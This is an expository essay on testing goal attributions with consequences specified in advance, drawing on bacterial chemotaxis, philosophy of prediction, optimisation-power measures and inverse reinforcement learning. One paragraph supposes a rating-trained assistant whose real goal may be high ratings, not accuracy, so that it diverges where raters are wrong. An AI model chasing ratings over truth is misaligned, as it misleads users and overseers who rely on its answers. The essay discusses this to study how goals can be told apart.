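# Attributing goals to bacteria and AI systems by consequences specified in advance

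## Goals, behaviour and the question of which goal a system has

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, swims towards food. Most people would say that reaching the food is its goal, although it has no brain and presumably no thoughts about food. Such statements are goal attributions, which *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) puts in the form "the goal of x is y", where x is an organism or something it does and y is an endpoint. People also make them about thermostats, missiles and AI systems. One way to test a goal attribution without crediting the system with thoughts is to specify a consequence in advance, independently of the behaviour it has to explain, and then check whether the behaviour brings it about. For organisms, the usual example is inclusive fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in reproducing its genes through its own offspring and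 its relatives.

The order of the two steps matters because a stretch of behaviour, taken alone, fits more than one goal. *E. coli* illustrates this well because biologists know in unusual detail how it navigates.

### How a cell that cannot steer finds food

An *E. coli* cell is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and swims by turning roughly six thin helical filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes two kinds of movement. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles, jerking about almost on the spot. After a tumble, it sets off in a new, more or less random direction, so it wanders if the water is the same everywhere. Runs last about one second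 on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

This machinery does not let the cell turn towards anything. The cell compares the present concentration with that of the recent past. Comparing the concentrations at its front and back would not show it the right direction, because a swimming cell always takes up more molecules in front, so every direction would seem good.

Berg and his colleagues measured how *E. coli* compares concentrations over time. They fixed a cell to glass by the stub of one filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and released a very brief pulse of aspartate, an amino acid that attracts the bacteria, from a pipette beside it. The motor was more likely than usual to turn in the running direction for about a second, then less likely for about three seconds, and then it returned to normal. Added up over time, the increase and the decrease were equal. At a steady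 concentration, the effects of the last second and the three seconds before it therefore cancel out, and the motor responds only to a change over those four seconds. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that the same weighting of recent concentrations accounts for the cells' responses to sudden steps, gradual ramps and waves of attractant.

In a gradient, a run that happens to point uphill takes the cell into higher concentrations, which delays the next tumble, so the cell travels further in that direction. On Berg's account, a downhill run lasts about as long as usual, and the bias comes from the longer uphill runs. Simpler accounts, such as *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003), have the cell tumble sooner when it is heading downhill. When Berg simulated 100 cells for ten minutes each, they drifted up the gradient at only 1.7 thousandths of a millimetre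 per second, about 8% of their swimming speed.

A rule that says what a system does in each situation, or how probably it does it, is a policy. The simulation contains one for the bacterium. Write d for the weighted concentration over the past second minus the weighted concentration over the three seconds before. While the cell is running, its rate of tumbling, per second, is

r = 1 if d ≤ 0, and r = 1 − kd if d > 0,

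where k is the strength of the response. Berg chose k so that r would just reach zero for a cell swimming straight up the gradient. The rule has no term for food, for a place or for offspring.

### Three goals for one track

Suppose an observer films one cell for half a minute as it drifts up a gradient of aspartate, then asks what its goal was. At least three answers fit the film. The goal may have been to make exactly these movements at these moments (the track goal), to reach more aspartate (the chemical goal), or to leave more copies of its genes, with aspartate as nourishment for growth and division (the gene goal). Each is a candidate goal, an outcome that someone proposes to test as the goal of the system.

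Writing each goal as a utility function makes them easier to compare. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome or history a number, with higher numbers for the more preferred ones. The track goal gives 1 to the filmed sequence of movements and 0 to every other sequence. The chemical goal gives each history the concentration of aspartate where the cell ends up. The gene goal gives each history the number of copies of the cell's genes that exist at some agreed later time. The filmed cell scores well on the chemical goal and probably on the gene goal. Its perfect score on the track goal is less impressive, since such a goal exists for any behaviour.

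The gene goal is appealing because of natural selection. Cells differ in ways that their descendants inherit, and differences that lead a cell to leave more descendants become common over the generations. This process has no planner and no aim, but it is the standard explanation of why bacteria have machinery for finding nutrients. It also explains why the chemical goal and the gene goal are so hard to tell apart in ordinary surroundings. According to the review *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, the chemicals that attract bacteria most strongly tend to be the ones they prefer to consume, so a cell that reaches more of the attractant has usually also reached a better place to grow.

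So the observer has to change the surroundings. The track goal is the quickest to rule out. If the cell's goal was to make exactly the movements it made, it should repeat them when the observer puts it back where it started and films it again. It will not, because the timing of its tumbles is partly random.

Separating the chemical goal from the gene goal requires an attractant that the cell cannot feed on. The cell should climb the gradient as before if its goal is more of the chemical, but climbing gains it nothing if its goal is more copies of its genes. Julius Adler, who pioneered the study of bacterial chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) in the 1960s, ran tests of this kind. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) recounts that he found *E. coli* approaches some chemicals that it cannot metabolise and ignores some that it metabolises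 extensively. These findings favour the chemical goal, but the paper also collects later results that point the other way. Other researchers saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, a nutrient, at levels similar to those at which Adler had seen no attraction, and the cell's approach to oxygen depends on its using the oxygen. Which goal predicts better seems to vary with the chemical.

Antibiotics provide a different test, using a poison instead of a useless lure. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable 3D Microfluidics Reveals Motility‐Driven Antibiotic Resistance Evolution in Gradients*, let *E. coli* swim along a channel towards a reservoir of one of three antibiotics. If the cells had the gene goal, we would expect them to avoid a lethal dose. They moved at random, as they did without an antibiotic, although the same strain gathered in large numbers when the reservoir held aspartate.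 But some of the cells that entered gentamicin at five or ten times the dose that normally stops growth went on to form colonies in its presence, so entering it may have benefited their genes. To predict movement from the gene goal, we therefore have to work out how each movement would affect the cell's descendants, which can be difficult. For the chemical goal, we need to know only the gradient, but this goal gives no prediction for substances that neither attract nor repel the cell.

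Even "more of the chemical" covers two goals. Berg describes a 1974 experiment in which an enzyme produced glutamate, another attractant, throughout the liquid, so that the concentration rose everywhere at once. A longer run in any direction brought a cell no more glutamate than a short one, but runs in every direction grew longer. The mechanism responds to a rise in concentration over the past few seconds, whether or not the cell's swimming caused it. A nearby condition of this kind is a proximate target, and a system can reach it without reaching the place or substance to which it normally leads.

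The question of which goal a system has also arises for animals and machines. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler the case of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat's crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird, and the obvious way to decide between them is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse came out. Heat-seeking missiles and thermostats made it natural, from the 1940s on, to speak of artefacts as having goals too. Tugby reports a counterexample to the idea that the designer's intention determines an artefact's goal. It comes from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In their example, a weapon might pursue innocent people even though its designer did not intend it to.

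Whether it is wise to rely on an AI system can depend on which of several candidate goals it has. Suppose engineers train an assistant to answer questions by adjusting it according to people's ratings, and its answers have been accurate in every test so far. This record fits the goal of answering accurately, but it fits the goal of obtaining high ratings equally well, as does a bare list of the answers the assistant gave. As long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, accuracy and high ratings go together, much as aspartate and growth do for the bacterium. The two goals favour different answers when the raters are wrong. Anyone who wants to use the assistant for such questions needs to know which goal predicts its behaviour there, and cannot find out from more tests on questions that the raters judge correctly.

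### The sharpshooter and the barn

In a well-known anecdote, a Texan fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the tightest cluster of bullet holes and claims to be a sharpshooter. He may be an excellent shot, but the holes being inside the target doesn't show it, because he could have painted a target that fitted them just as well if he had fired with his eyes shut.

If the man paints the target around his tightest cluster of shots, the cluster will be inside it with probability 1 whether he is a marksman or a hopeless shot, so finding it there doesn't change the odds between the two. Suppose he had painted the target first, and that a marksman would hit it nine times in ten and a hopeless shot once in ten. A single hit would then multiply the odds that he is a marksman by nine. He can still test his claim by leaving the target where it is and firing again.

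In retrospective attribution, an observer chooses the goal after seeing the behaviour so that the two fit. For example, the observer might film a cell, write down its movements and announce that its goal was to make those movements. If a second film shows different movements, the observer can amend the list to match. Attributing a chemical goal, such as reaching aspartate, can go wrong in the same way. If the observer picked aspartate only because the cell ended up near it, the first film is no evidence that aspartate was the goal. Support has to come from films that the observer had not seen when choosing the goal.

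### Three uses of goal talk in biology

Biologists who study these cells use the language of purpose. Berg (2000), in *Motile Behavior of Bacteria*, describes *E. coli* as "deciding whether life is getting better or worse". Okasha distinguishes three kinds of goal talk, and the strength of a claim like Berg's depends on which kind it is.

In the middle of the twentieth century, biologists and philosophers tried to say what distinguishes goal-directed processes, such as a tadpole's development or a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides such a process to an endpoint, where it stops. His examples included a bacterium's movement towards more oxygen. The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked instead to the behaviour and its organisation. On his view, a goal-directed system can reach the same outcome from different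 starting points and by different routes, and it compensates for disturbances to itself or its surroundings. Neither account requires the system to have thoughts. Okasha doubts that all the processes traditionally called goal-directed have anything deep in common, and suspects that people may group them together because they all look like the work of an agent with an aim.

Researchers on animal cognition use a stricter definition, on which behaviour is goal-directed only if it results from the animal's mental representation of the goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test with rats that press a lever for a reward. The experimenter first conditions the rat to find the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing anyway, the pressing is a habit. If the pressing depends on whether the rat still wants the reward, it meets one of Dickinson's two conditions for a goal-directed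 action. The other is that it depends on whether pressing actually produces the reward. Behaviour can look planned without meeting the researchers' definition. Hunting *Portia* spiders make long detours round obstacles, out of sight of their prey, but experiments traced the detours to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view. Okasha thinks it likely that some animals do represent goals. The standard example of behaviour without such a representation is an insect's flight towards light, which Mayr and Nagel would have counted as goal-directed.

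The remaining use is in evolutionary biology, where authors treat an organism's traits as means to its survival and reproduction. An evolutionary biologist may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. "Want" here refers to the behaviour's evolutionary function, the advantage that explains why it spread. No one thinks the bee actually has this wish, since its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. Okasha defends this way of speaking as useful for thinking about organisms whose traits mostly serve one end.

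The three uses overlap, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing. Mayr counted an animal's deliberate pursuit of a represented goal as one kind of goal-directed behaviour. Writers who use the evolutionary idiom borrow "wants" and "knows" from psychology, but use them only as if they applied. They also treat a behaviour's function as the organism's goal, while many writers in the older debate carefully distinguished the two.

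The statement "the swimming bacterium's goal is to reach more oxygen" describes where a process ends, while "its goal is to leave more copies of its genes" concerns why the bacterium has that process. Someone can consistently accept both, and neither implies that the cell has a wish. They conflict only when someone uses them to predict where the cell will swim next, and then an attractant with no food value is enough to make the predictions differ.

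## What it takes for a consequence to be specified in advance

An attractant with no food value can decide between the chemical goal and the gene goal because a biologist can state both without looking at where the cell swims. Nobody can state the track goal that way. This difference suggests a test for goal attributions. A goal attribution passes if the outcome it names meets three conditions:

1. Independence: someone can name the outcome without using the behaviour it has to explain.
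2. Improbability: the outcome would be unlikely if the system were not directed at it.
3. Predictability: someone can predict the outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it.

The system need not foresee anything. *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls a system "pseudoconsequentialist" if it behaves in some ways as if it chose its outputs for the futures they lead to, but has no explicit model or forecast. Its example is natural selection, which can design whole organisms around the consequence of reproduction. The outcome itself has no established name. "A-priori specifiable consequence" would work if "a priori" means only that one can name the outcome without looking at the system's behaviour.

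### Earlier in time, or independent of the behaviour

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the independence condition a strict form, which he called the rule of predesignation. In *§16. Reasoning from Samples*, he requires investigators to decide which characteristic they are looking for before they examine a sample. To show what happens otherwise, he took the first name on each of five pages of a biographical index. Four of the five men had known dates. All four had died on a day of the month divisible by three. All four had also died in a year with a curious property: double the year, add one, and the last digit of the result is the tens digit of the year. (1794 gives 3589, which ends in 9.)

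Only one year in ten has this property, so by chance all four men would share it in about one sample in 10,000. The result would have been remarkable if Peirce had named the property before he opened the index. But he found it by studying the four dates, and any sample is unusual in countless ways. His rule allows people to get ideas from data. In the 1908 manuscript *A Neglected Argument*, he asks only that the test sample leave out the cases that suggested the hypothesis.

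Predesignation requires an observer to name the target before the behaviour occurs. This is easy to check, but it doesn't ensure that the target was chosen independently of the behaviour. Suppose an observer fills 1,000 envelopes, each naming a different spot in the dish, and seals them before the camera starts. Afterwards, the observer opens only the envelope that names the spot where the cell ended up. The observer wrote that target down in advance but used the behaviour to select it.

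A hypothesis can also come after the evidence and still be independent of it. Astronomers already knew how Mercury's orbit slowly shifts when Einstein built his general theory of relativity. According to the philosopher Elie Zahar, Einstein did not use the shift in building the theory, so the shift could still count as a test of it. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel, meaning that the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, whether or not anyone knew of it at the time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018).

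John Worrall, who developed this idea from the 1970s on, often illustrates it with the wave theory of light. Light from a sodium lamp makes a pattern of bright and dark fringes after passing through two slits. The wave theory does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the spacing of the fringes. A different spacing would have led to a different wavelength, so the fringes support the claim that sodium light is a wave of this length only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. Once the wavelength is fixed, a successful prediction about another experiment, for example with a single slit, supports the theory even without that separate evidence.

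Critics such as Jarrett Leplin objected that use-novelty makes a theory's standing depend on what its author happened to be thinking. Worrall's later view largely avoids this objection, because what matters is whether anyone *needed* the evidence to arrive at the theory, even if the author used it.

A biologist who has watched a bacterium for years may still propose inclusive fitness as its goal, because that target can be derived without using observations of the bacterium's behaviour. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, argued from the theory of natural selection that organisms tend to end up acting as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. For a machine, a design document can provide an independent target. If engineers watch an unfamiliar device for a month and then find its specification, the target in the specification is independent of what they saw, unless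 someone rewrote it to list the device's faults as intended features. An independent target still has to be tested, because the device may fail to do what its designers wrote down.

Goals can have adjustable parts. "More copies of its genes" is a definite goal only if we say when to count the copies. Suppose that bacteria swim into an antibiotic that kills many of them within hours, but a week later the survivors have founded a large colony. Someone who wanted to keep attributing this goal to the bacteria could count after a week instead of after a day. But if they chose a week only because the goal then fits, they can't also use these bacteria as evidence for the goal and would have to test it on a new batch.

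### The case against requiring either

Some philosophers deny that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly because the hypothesis came first, or because nobody used the evidence to build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute back to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not carry special weight with scientists. John Maynard Keynes thought prediction is appealing because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and this reason strengthens the hypothesis. In his view, a guess made without such a reason gains nothing from coming first.

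Colin Howson, who agrees with Keynes, imagines an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, replacing each one, and proposes that the proportion in the urn is about the same as in the draws. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was derived from them. Deborah Mayo's example is the average SAT score of a class, calculated from the students' scores. The calculated average would have fitted the scores whatever they were, but a false average could not have fitted them. Mayo therefore considers the test severe, meaning that the hypothesis would very probably have failed it if it were false.

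These examples refute the view that a hypothesis never gains support from the data used to build it. They do not justify retrospective attribution, but the urn example shows how a film can support the goal it suggested. Suppose a biologist already has good reason to believe that a mutant strain climbs gradients of either aspartate or serine, another amino acid, but not both. One clear film of the strain climbing towards serine would settle which one it climbs, even if she named serine only after watching, because she had only two goals to choose from. An observer who lists a cell's movements, by contrast, could have written any list.

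Patrick Maher's thought experiment is a better argument for caring about who predicted what, and when. Before a coin is tossed 100 times, a forecaster predicts every result, ending in heads. The first 99 tosses show no evident pattern, but the forecaster is right about all of them. A spectator then recites those 99 results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. The two now assert the same sequence on the same evidence, but most people would trust the forecaster more about the last toss. Maher's explanation is that the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the forecaster almost certainly has a reliable method, even if nobody knows what it is.

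Marc Lange changed the example so that the coin strictly alternates between tails and heads. The forecaster's advantage then largely disappears, because the spectator can see a pattern that connects the tosses. For a similar reason, a simple goal found after the fact may deserve more credit than a complicated one, which is part of the case for weighting goals by simplicity. The independence condition is therefore best understood as a safeguard. An observer who breaks it may still have the goal right, but needs to explain how many other goals would have been acceptable.

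### Predicting the end without the steps

An astronomer can name the place and minute of a total solar eclipse years ahead, and the Moon's shadow will cover very few places at that minute. Casting a shadow there is not the Moon's goal, although the eclipse seems to meet the conditions of independence and improbability. To predict the eclipse, the astronomer has to calculate how the Earth, Moon and Sun will move from their present positions. If something knocked the Moon off course, its shadow would miss the predicted place.

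The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different kind of prediction in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He believed that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was a better player than a certain "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster, and asked what this belief led him to expect. It did not change his guesses about their moves, because in any position he would guess the best move he could find himself, whichever of them was playing. It changed only his prediction of how the game would end, since he put more probability on final positions in which Kasparov had won. Although a vast number of positions fit that description, a vast number of others would have proved him wrong.

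His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city. He must know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the roads. Predicting an outcome from a goal therefore also requires an estimate of the system's competence. No one would predict that a beginner will beat Kasparov, however much the beginner wants to win, so the test will miss goals that a system is too weak to reach.

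One reader offered the counterexample of a pinball. Its path off the bumpers is hard to calculate, the reader wrote, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, contains a similar objection that nobody can predict a single fair coin toss, but it is easy to predict that about half of many tosses will be heads.

The coin tosses meet the predictability condition but not the improbability condition. More than 99.8% of possible sequences of 1,000 tosses contain between 450 and 550 heads, so we should expect a result in this range even if nothing directs the tosses. The pinball is a harder case because the hole takes up only a small part of the table. Reaching it would be surprising for a ball that could come to rest anywhere, but not for a ball on a slope. The ball differs more clearly from the friend driving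 to the airport when something blocks its path. If someone blocks the hole, the ball stops against the barrier, even if a short climb would take it to another way down, whereas the friend responds to a blocked road by taking another, even one that at first leads away from the airport.

Another reader proposed a sharper distinction. We can work out that the ball will reach the bottom from the probability of each bounce at each bumper, but to predict Kasparov's win we have to know that he is trying to win. This would exclude the bacterium, since Berg could simulate its drift up the gradient from a rule for tumbling that does not mention a destination. The distinction is also doubtful for Kasparov, because someone who knew the probability of each move he and his opponent would make in every possible position could, in principle, calculate how often he would win. No human can do this, but then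 the distinction depends on the observer's abilities as well as on the system. Yudkowsky accepts this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he says that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to think about the person's goals.

So the predictability condition should not require the steps to be unpredictable. Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. We understand how it works, but we don't need to know what the weather will be, how many people will come in or when the heating will switch on to predict the room's temperature.

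### Improbability in bits

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure how improbable an outcome is, which he calls optimisation power. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes, from best to worst for the candidate goal, and a measure of how much of the space of outcomes each set takes up. If the number of outcomes is finite, we can simply count them. We take the outcome that the system reached, count all the outcomes at least as good, and divide by the total. The optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share:

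optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each further bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a system reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is a quarter and the optimisation power is 2 bits. If a system reaches the 1,000th best of 1,000,000 outcomes, the share is 1 in 1,000 and the optimisation power is log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97 bits.

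The measure also works when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose the outcomes are the points from 0 to 1, with lower points better and regions of equal length equally likely. Landing at 0.001 is then also worth about 10 bits. *Draft introduction to optimization* points out that landing exactly on 0 would be worth infinitely many bits, because the chance of hitting a single point is zero.

Counting every outcome equally is a special case. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sets out the general problem using a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. We can then replace the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached with their total probability under this distribution.

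For the bacterium, a natural baseline is the same cell with its response to aspartate switched off, so that it tumbles about once a second wherever it is. If each tumble points it in a random direction, it will typically end up roughly 0.4 millimetres up or down the gradient after ten minutes. Berg's simulated cells drifted about 1 millimetre up the gradient in that time. Slightly less than 1% of the unresponsive cells would get that far, so the drift scores about 7 bits against the chemical goal. After forty minutes in a long enough gradient, it would score about 20 bits, because steady drift grows in proportion to time while random spread grows only with the square root of time. A score in bits therefore means little unless we know how long the observer watched.

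### What it costs to choose the target afterwards

All these figures assume that nobody used the outcome to choose the ranking. Suppose instead that an observer has a list of 1,024 candidate goals, each with its own best 1,000 of the same 1,000,000 outcomes. The observer watches the system and then announces a goal that ranks the outcome among its best 1,000. If the system is not directed at anything and all outcomes are equally likely, each goal on the list has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the outcome that highly. On average, 1,024 ÷ 1,000 goals will do so, or slightly more than one, so finding one is about what we should expect from a system with no goal.

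We can allow for this by subtracting the logarithm of the number of candidates:

corrected power = −log₂(p) − log₂(N)

Here p is the probability that an undirected system does at least this well on one candidate goal, and N is the number of candidates. In the example, log₂(1,024) is 10, so the correction subtracts all of the roughly 10 bits. An outcome worth 20 bits would have 10 left. Statisticians make the same adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, when they multiply the probability of a chance result by the number of hypotheses tested.

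In 1959, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Leslie Kish discussed a study of child-rearing that compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. Several of the correlations were high, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to be high by chance.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* raises the problem with a coin that lands in some random-looking order over 30 flips. How do we know that no mind wanted exactly this order? There are 2³⁰ possible orders, about a billion, so getting a wanted one would count as 30 bits of optimisation. But a mind could have wanted any of them, so we have to subtract 30 bits for picking the target after seeing the flips, which leaves none. Yudkowsky puts it differently. He compares evidence to money: observers spend some of it to infer that an optimiser exists,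 what its target is and how powerful it is, and they profit only if these inferences then explain, or preferably predict, enough of the remaining evidence.

The hard part is deciding on N, which has to include every goal the observer would have been willing to announce if the outcome had been different, even those that never came to mind. The observer with the envelopes had 1,000 candidates. The biologist choosing between aspartate and serine had two, which means a penalty of only 1 bit. N may be close to 1 for someone who takes inclusive fitness from the theory of selection, but it increases with each extra date on which they would have been willing to count the genes.

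An observer who selects the evidence, for example by filming 1,024 cells and showing only the one that came closest to the target, has to make the same correction even if the target never changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Peter Achinstein thinks that factors such as the procedure for selecting the evidence explain why prediction seems to have a special value.

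### What the baseline has to assume

Reaching one of the best 1,000 outcomes in 1,000,000 is worth about 10 bits if we assume that an undirected system is equally likely to reach each outcome. If gravity or another undirected process would lead to one of the best 1,000 half the time, getting there is worth only 1 bit. The pinball's arrival in the hole is worth far fewer bits for this reason. The number of bits also depends on how the outcomes are divided. Counting ten slightly different good endings separately, but lumping the bad ones together, makes success look more common than it is.

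The correction for N also assumes that an undirected system is about equally likely to do well by each candidate. If some candidates are easier than others, we have to add up their separate probabilities instead of multiplying one probability by N. The candidates need not be independent. If they are, an undirected system will do well by at least one of the 1,024 about 64% of the time. If many of them are nearly the same goal, such as reaching spots very close together, the chance is smaller and subtracting the full 10 bits is too much. As long as N and the baseline are right, the correction never subtracts too little.

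Even with the corrected number, we cannot judge how strongly the outcome supports the goal attribution until we know how probable the outcome would be if the system had the goal, as with the sharpshooter. If a system with the goal would reach one of the best 1,000 outcomes once in 500 attempts, and an undirected system would do so once in 1,000, a success only doubles the odds in favour of the goal, even if someone named the target in advance. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that an outcome can also count against the goal. If we know that any system with the goal would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth only 10 bits is evidence that this system does not have it.

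## Why any behaviour can be said to serve some goal

If an observer chooses a goal after seeing the behaviour, its fit with the behaviour is weaker evidence that the system has that goal when the observer would have accepted more goals. If anything can count as a goal, the observer will always find one, because every possible behaviour serves at least one goal perfectly. This is the trivialisation problem, and it arises even for something that does nothing.

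### A goal for a rock

Take a rock that lies on a hillside for an hour, and call its history over that hour h*. Define a utility function U as follows:

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history h.

The rock's history scores 1, the highest possible score, so by this utility function the rock did as well as anything could. If it had rolled ten metres down the slope, the observer could have assigned the 1 to that history instead. The bacterium's track goal is constructed in the same way from a film.

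A utility function can cover what the system would have done in other circumstances as well as what happened. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, defined a utility function U(h, a), where h is everything that has happened so far and a is the next action. It gives 1 if the system's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The system's own policy scores 1 at every step, and any other policy has a lower total.

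Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, considers a creature that just twitches on the ground. It may want to make the right twitch in each situation, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. It may want the universe to unfold exactly as it is unfolding, including its own twitches. Or it may be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case nothing it does could be a mistake.

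Shah's version needs a small repair if some policies keep the system going longer than others. Suppose the creature's policy takes it over a cliff at the third step, so that it collects 3 points. If it departed from the policy at that step and survived to the tenth, it would lose 1 point and gain 7, for a total of 9, so its actual policy would not be optimal. Giving no points after the first departure fixes this.

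The filmed bacterium scores 1 on the track goal, but its policy is not optimal for that goal because it is partly random. A cell that repeated the filmed movements every time would do much better.

### The argument over "may be interpreted"

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted a concept of purpose that would apply to both machines and organisms. They considered only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not the object's internal structure. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

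Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admitted that this wording might seem too vague to be useful, but defended the concept by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions. The three authors also denied that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose, a clock's orderly movement has no specific final condition, and people can fire a gun at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose of its own.

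The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definition made everything purposive. A clock, for example, runs on energy stored in its spring, and when the spring runs down, the hands stop at a definite place on the dial. Someone could interpret the whole run as directed at stopping there, and the definition gives no reason to reject that.

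Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper. His targets included the idea that a system may reach a final condition, and their concept of the vague as opposed to the general. A vague word like "bald" has borderline cases, but it still separates some people from others. If every behaviour "may be interpreted" as serving a goal, the definition is too general to separate any behaviour from the rest, however precisely we word it.

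The 1943 paper also has a more demanding criterion, negative feedback, in which signals from the goal at some time correct the behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour could be considered to require it. The target affects the torpedo's course, whereas the place where the clock's hands will stop has no effect on their movement. The weapon that pursues innocent people against its designer's intention also shows why Rosenblueth and Wiener could not simply rely on what the designer wanted. But feedback corrects errors relative to a goal, so an observer still has to specify the goal, preferably before seeing where the system ends up.

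### Rewards that fit every policy

The same problem later arose in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward at each step, and engineers adjust its policy so that it collects more. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers the reward function which that behaviour maximises. A key difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many different reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

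The simplest reward function that makes a given behaviour optimal is zero everywhere. Every policy then collects a total of 0, so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes such solutions as "just silly", but they satisfy the definition of optimality. Watching the system for longer does not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

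The paper *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns against concluding that rewards are never identifiable. In maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a system also receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. If the reward is zero everywhere, only the bonus remains, so the best policy is to take every action equally often. The zero reward therefore no longer fits a system that favours some actions.

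The bonus doesn't solve the whole problem. If α is its weight, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(reward/α). Suppose a system faces a single choice between running and tumbling, and runs 80% of the time. For this mixture to be optimal, the reward for running must exceed the reward for tumbling by α ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39α. We can construct a reward for any other mixture of the two in the same way. If we set the reward for each action to α times the logarithm of its observed probability, the observed mixture becomes the only optimal one. With the bonus, no single reward fits every policy, but any policy that takes each action at least sometimes still has a reward that fits it.

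### One wrong move

The zero reward is an unimpressive goal partly because it fits every policy equally well. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) presents a stronger result: each deterministic policy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, has a goal that no other policy serves equally well. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

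McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who wants to know whether a robot acts as if it had a goal. The robot has finite sets of possible inputs and actions, and time passes in steps. The theorist already knows the robot's entire policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The theorist must then describe an imaginary world, called a teleo-environment, in which the policy would make sense. At each step this world takes in the robot's action and returns an input, along with a signal, hidden from the robot, that marks success or no success. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

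For any deterministic policy, a theorist can describe an imaginary world in which the first departure from it rules out any later success. In a simple version, every possible input has some chance of arriving. As long as the robot has followed its actual policy, it has a 1 in 2 chance of success at each step. After any departure, its chance is zero at every later step. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the formal treatment.

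If the robot always follows the policy, its probability of having failed so far halves at each step, so it will succeed eventually with probability 1. If it departs from the policy at the fourth step, it has had only three chances, so the probability that it never succeeds is 1/8. Every departure lowers the probability of success, though by less if it comes later or only after a rare input. The actual policy is therefore the only one that succeeds with probability 1.

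The imaginary world does not have to resemble the real one. If a bacterium's tumbles followed a fixed rule with no randomness, the construction would treat the cell as acting as if one mistimed tumble would ruin it permanently. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers usually know the environment and vary only the reward. McGregor and colleagues let the theorist vary both the environment and the reward, because they count the imaginary world as part of what the system "believes".

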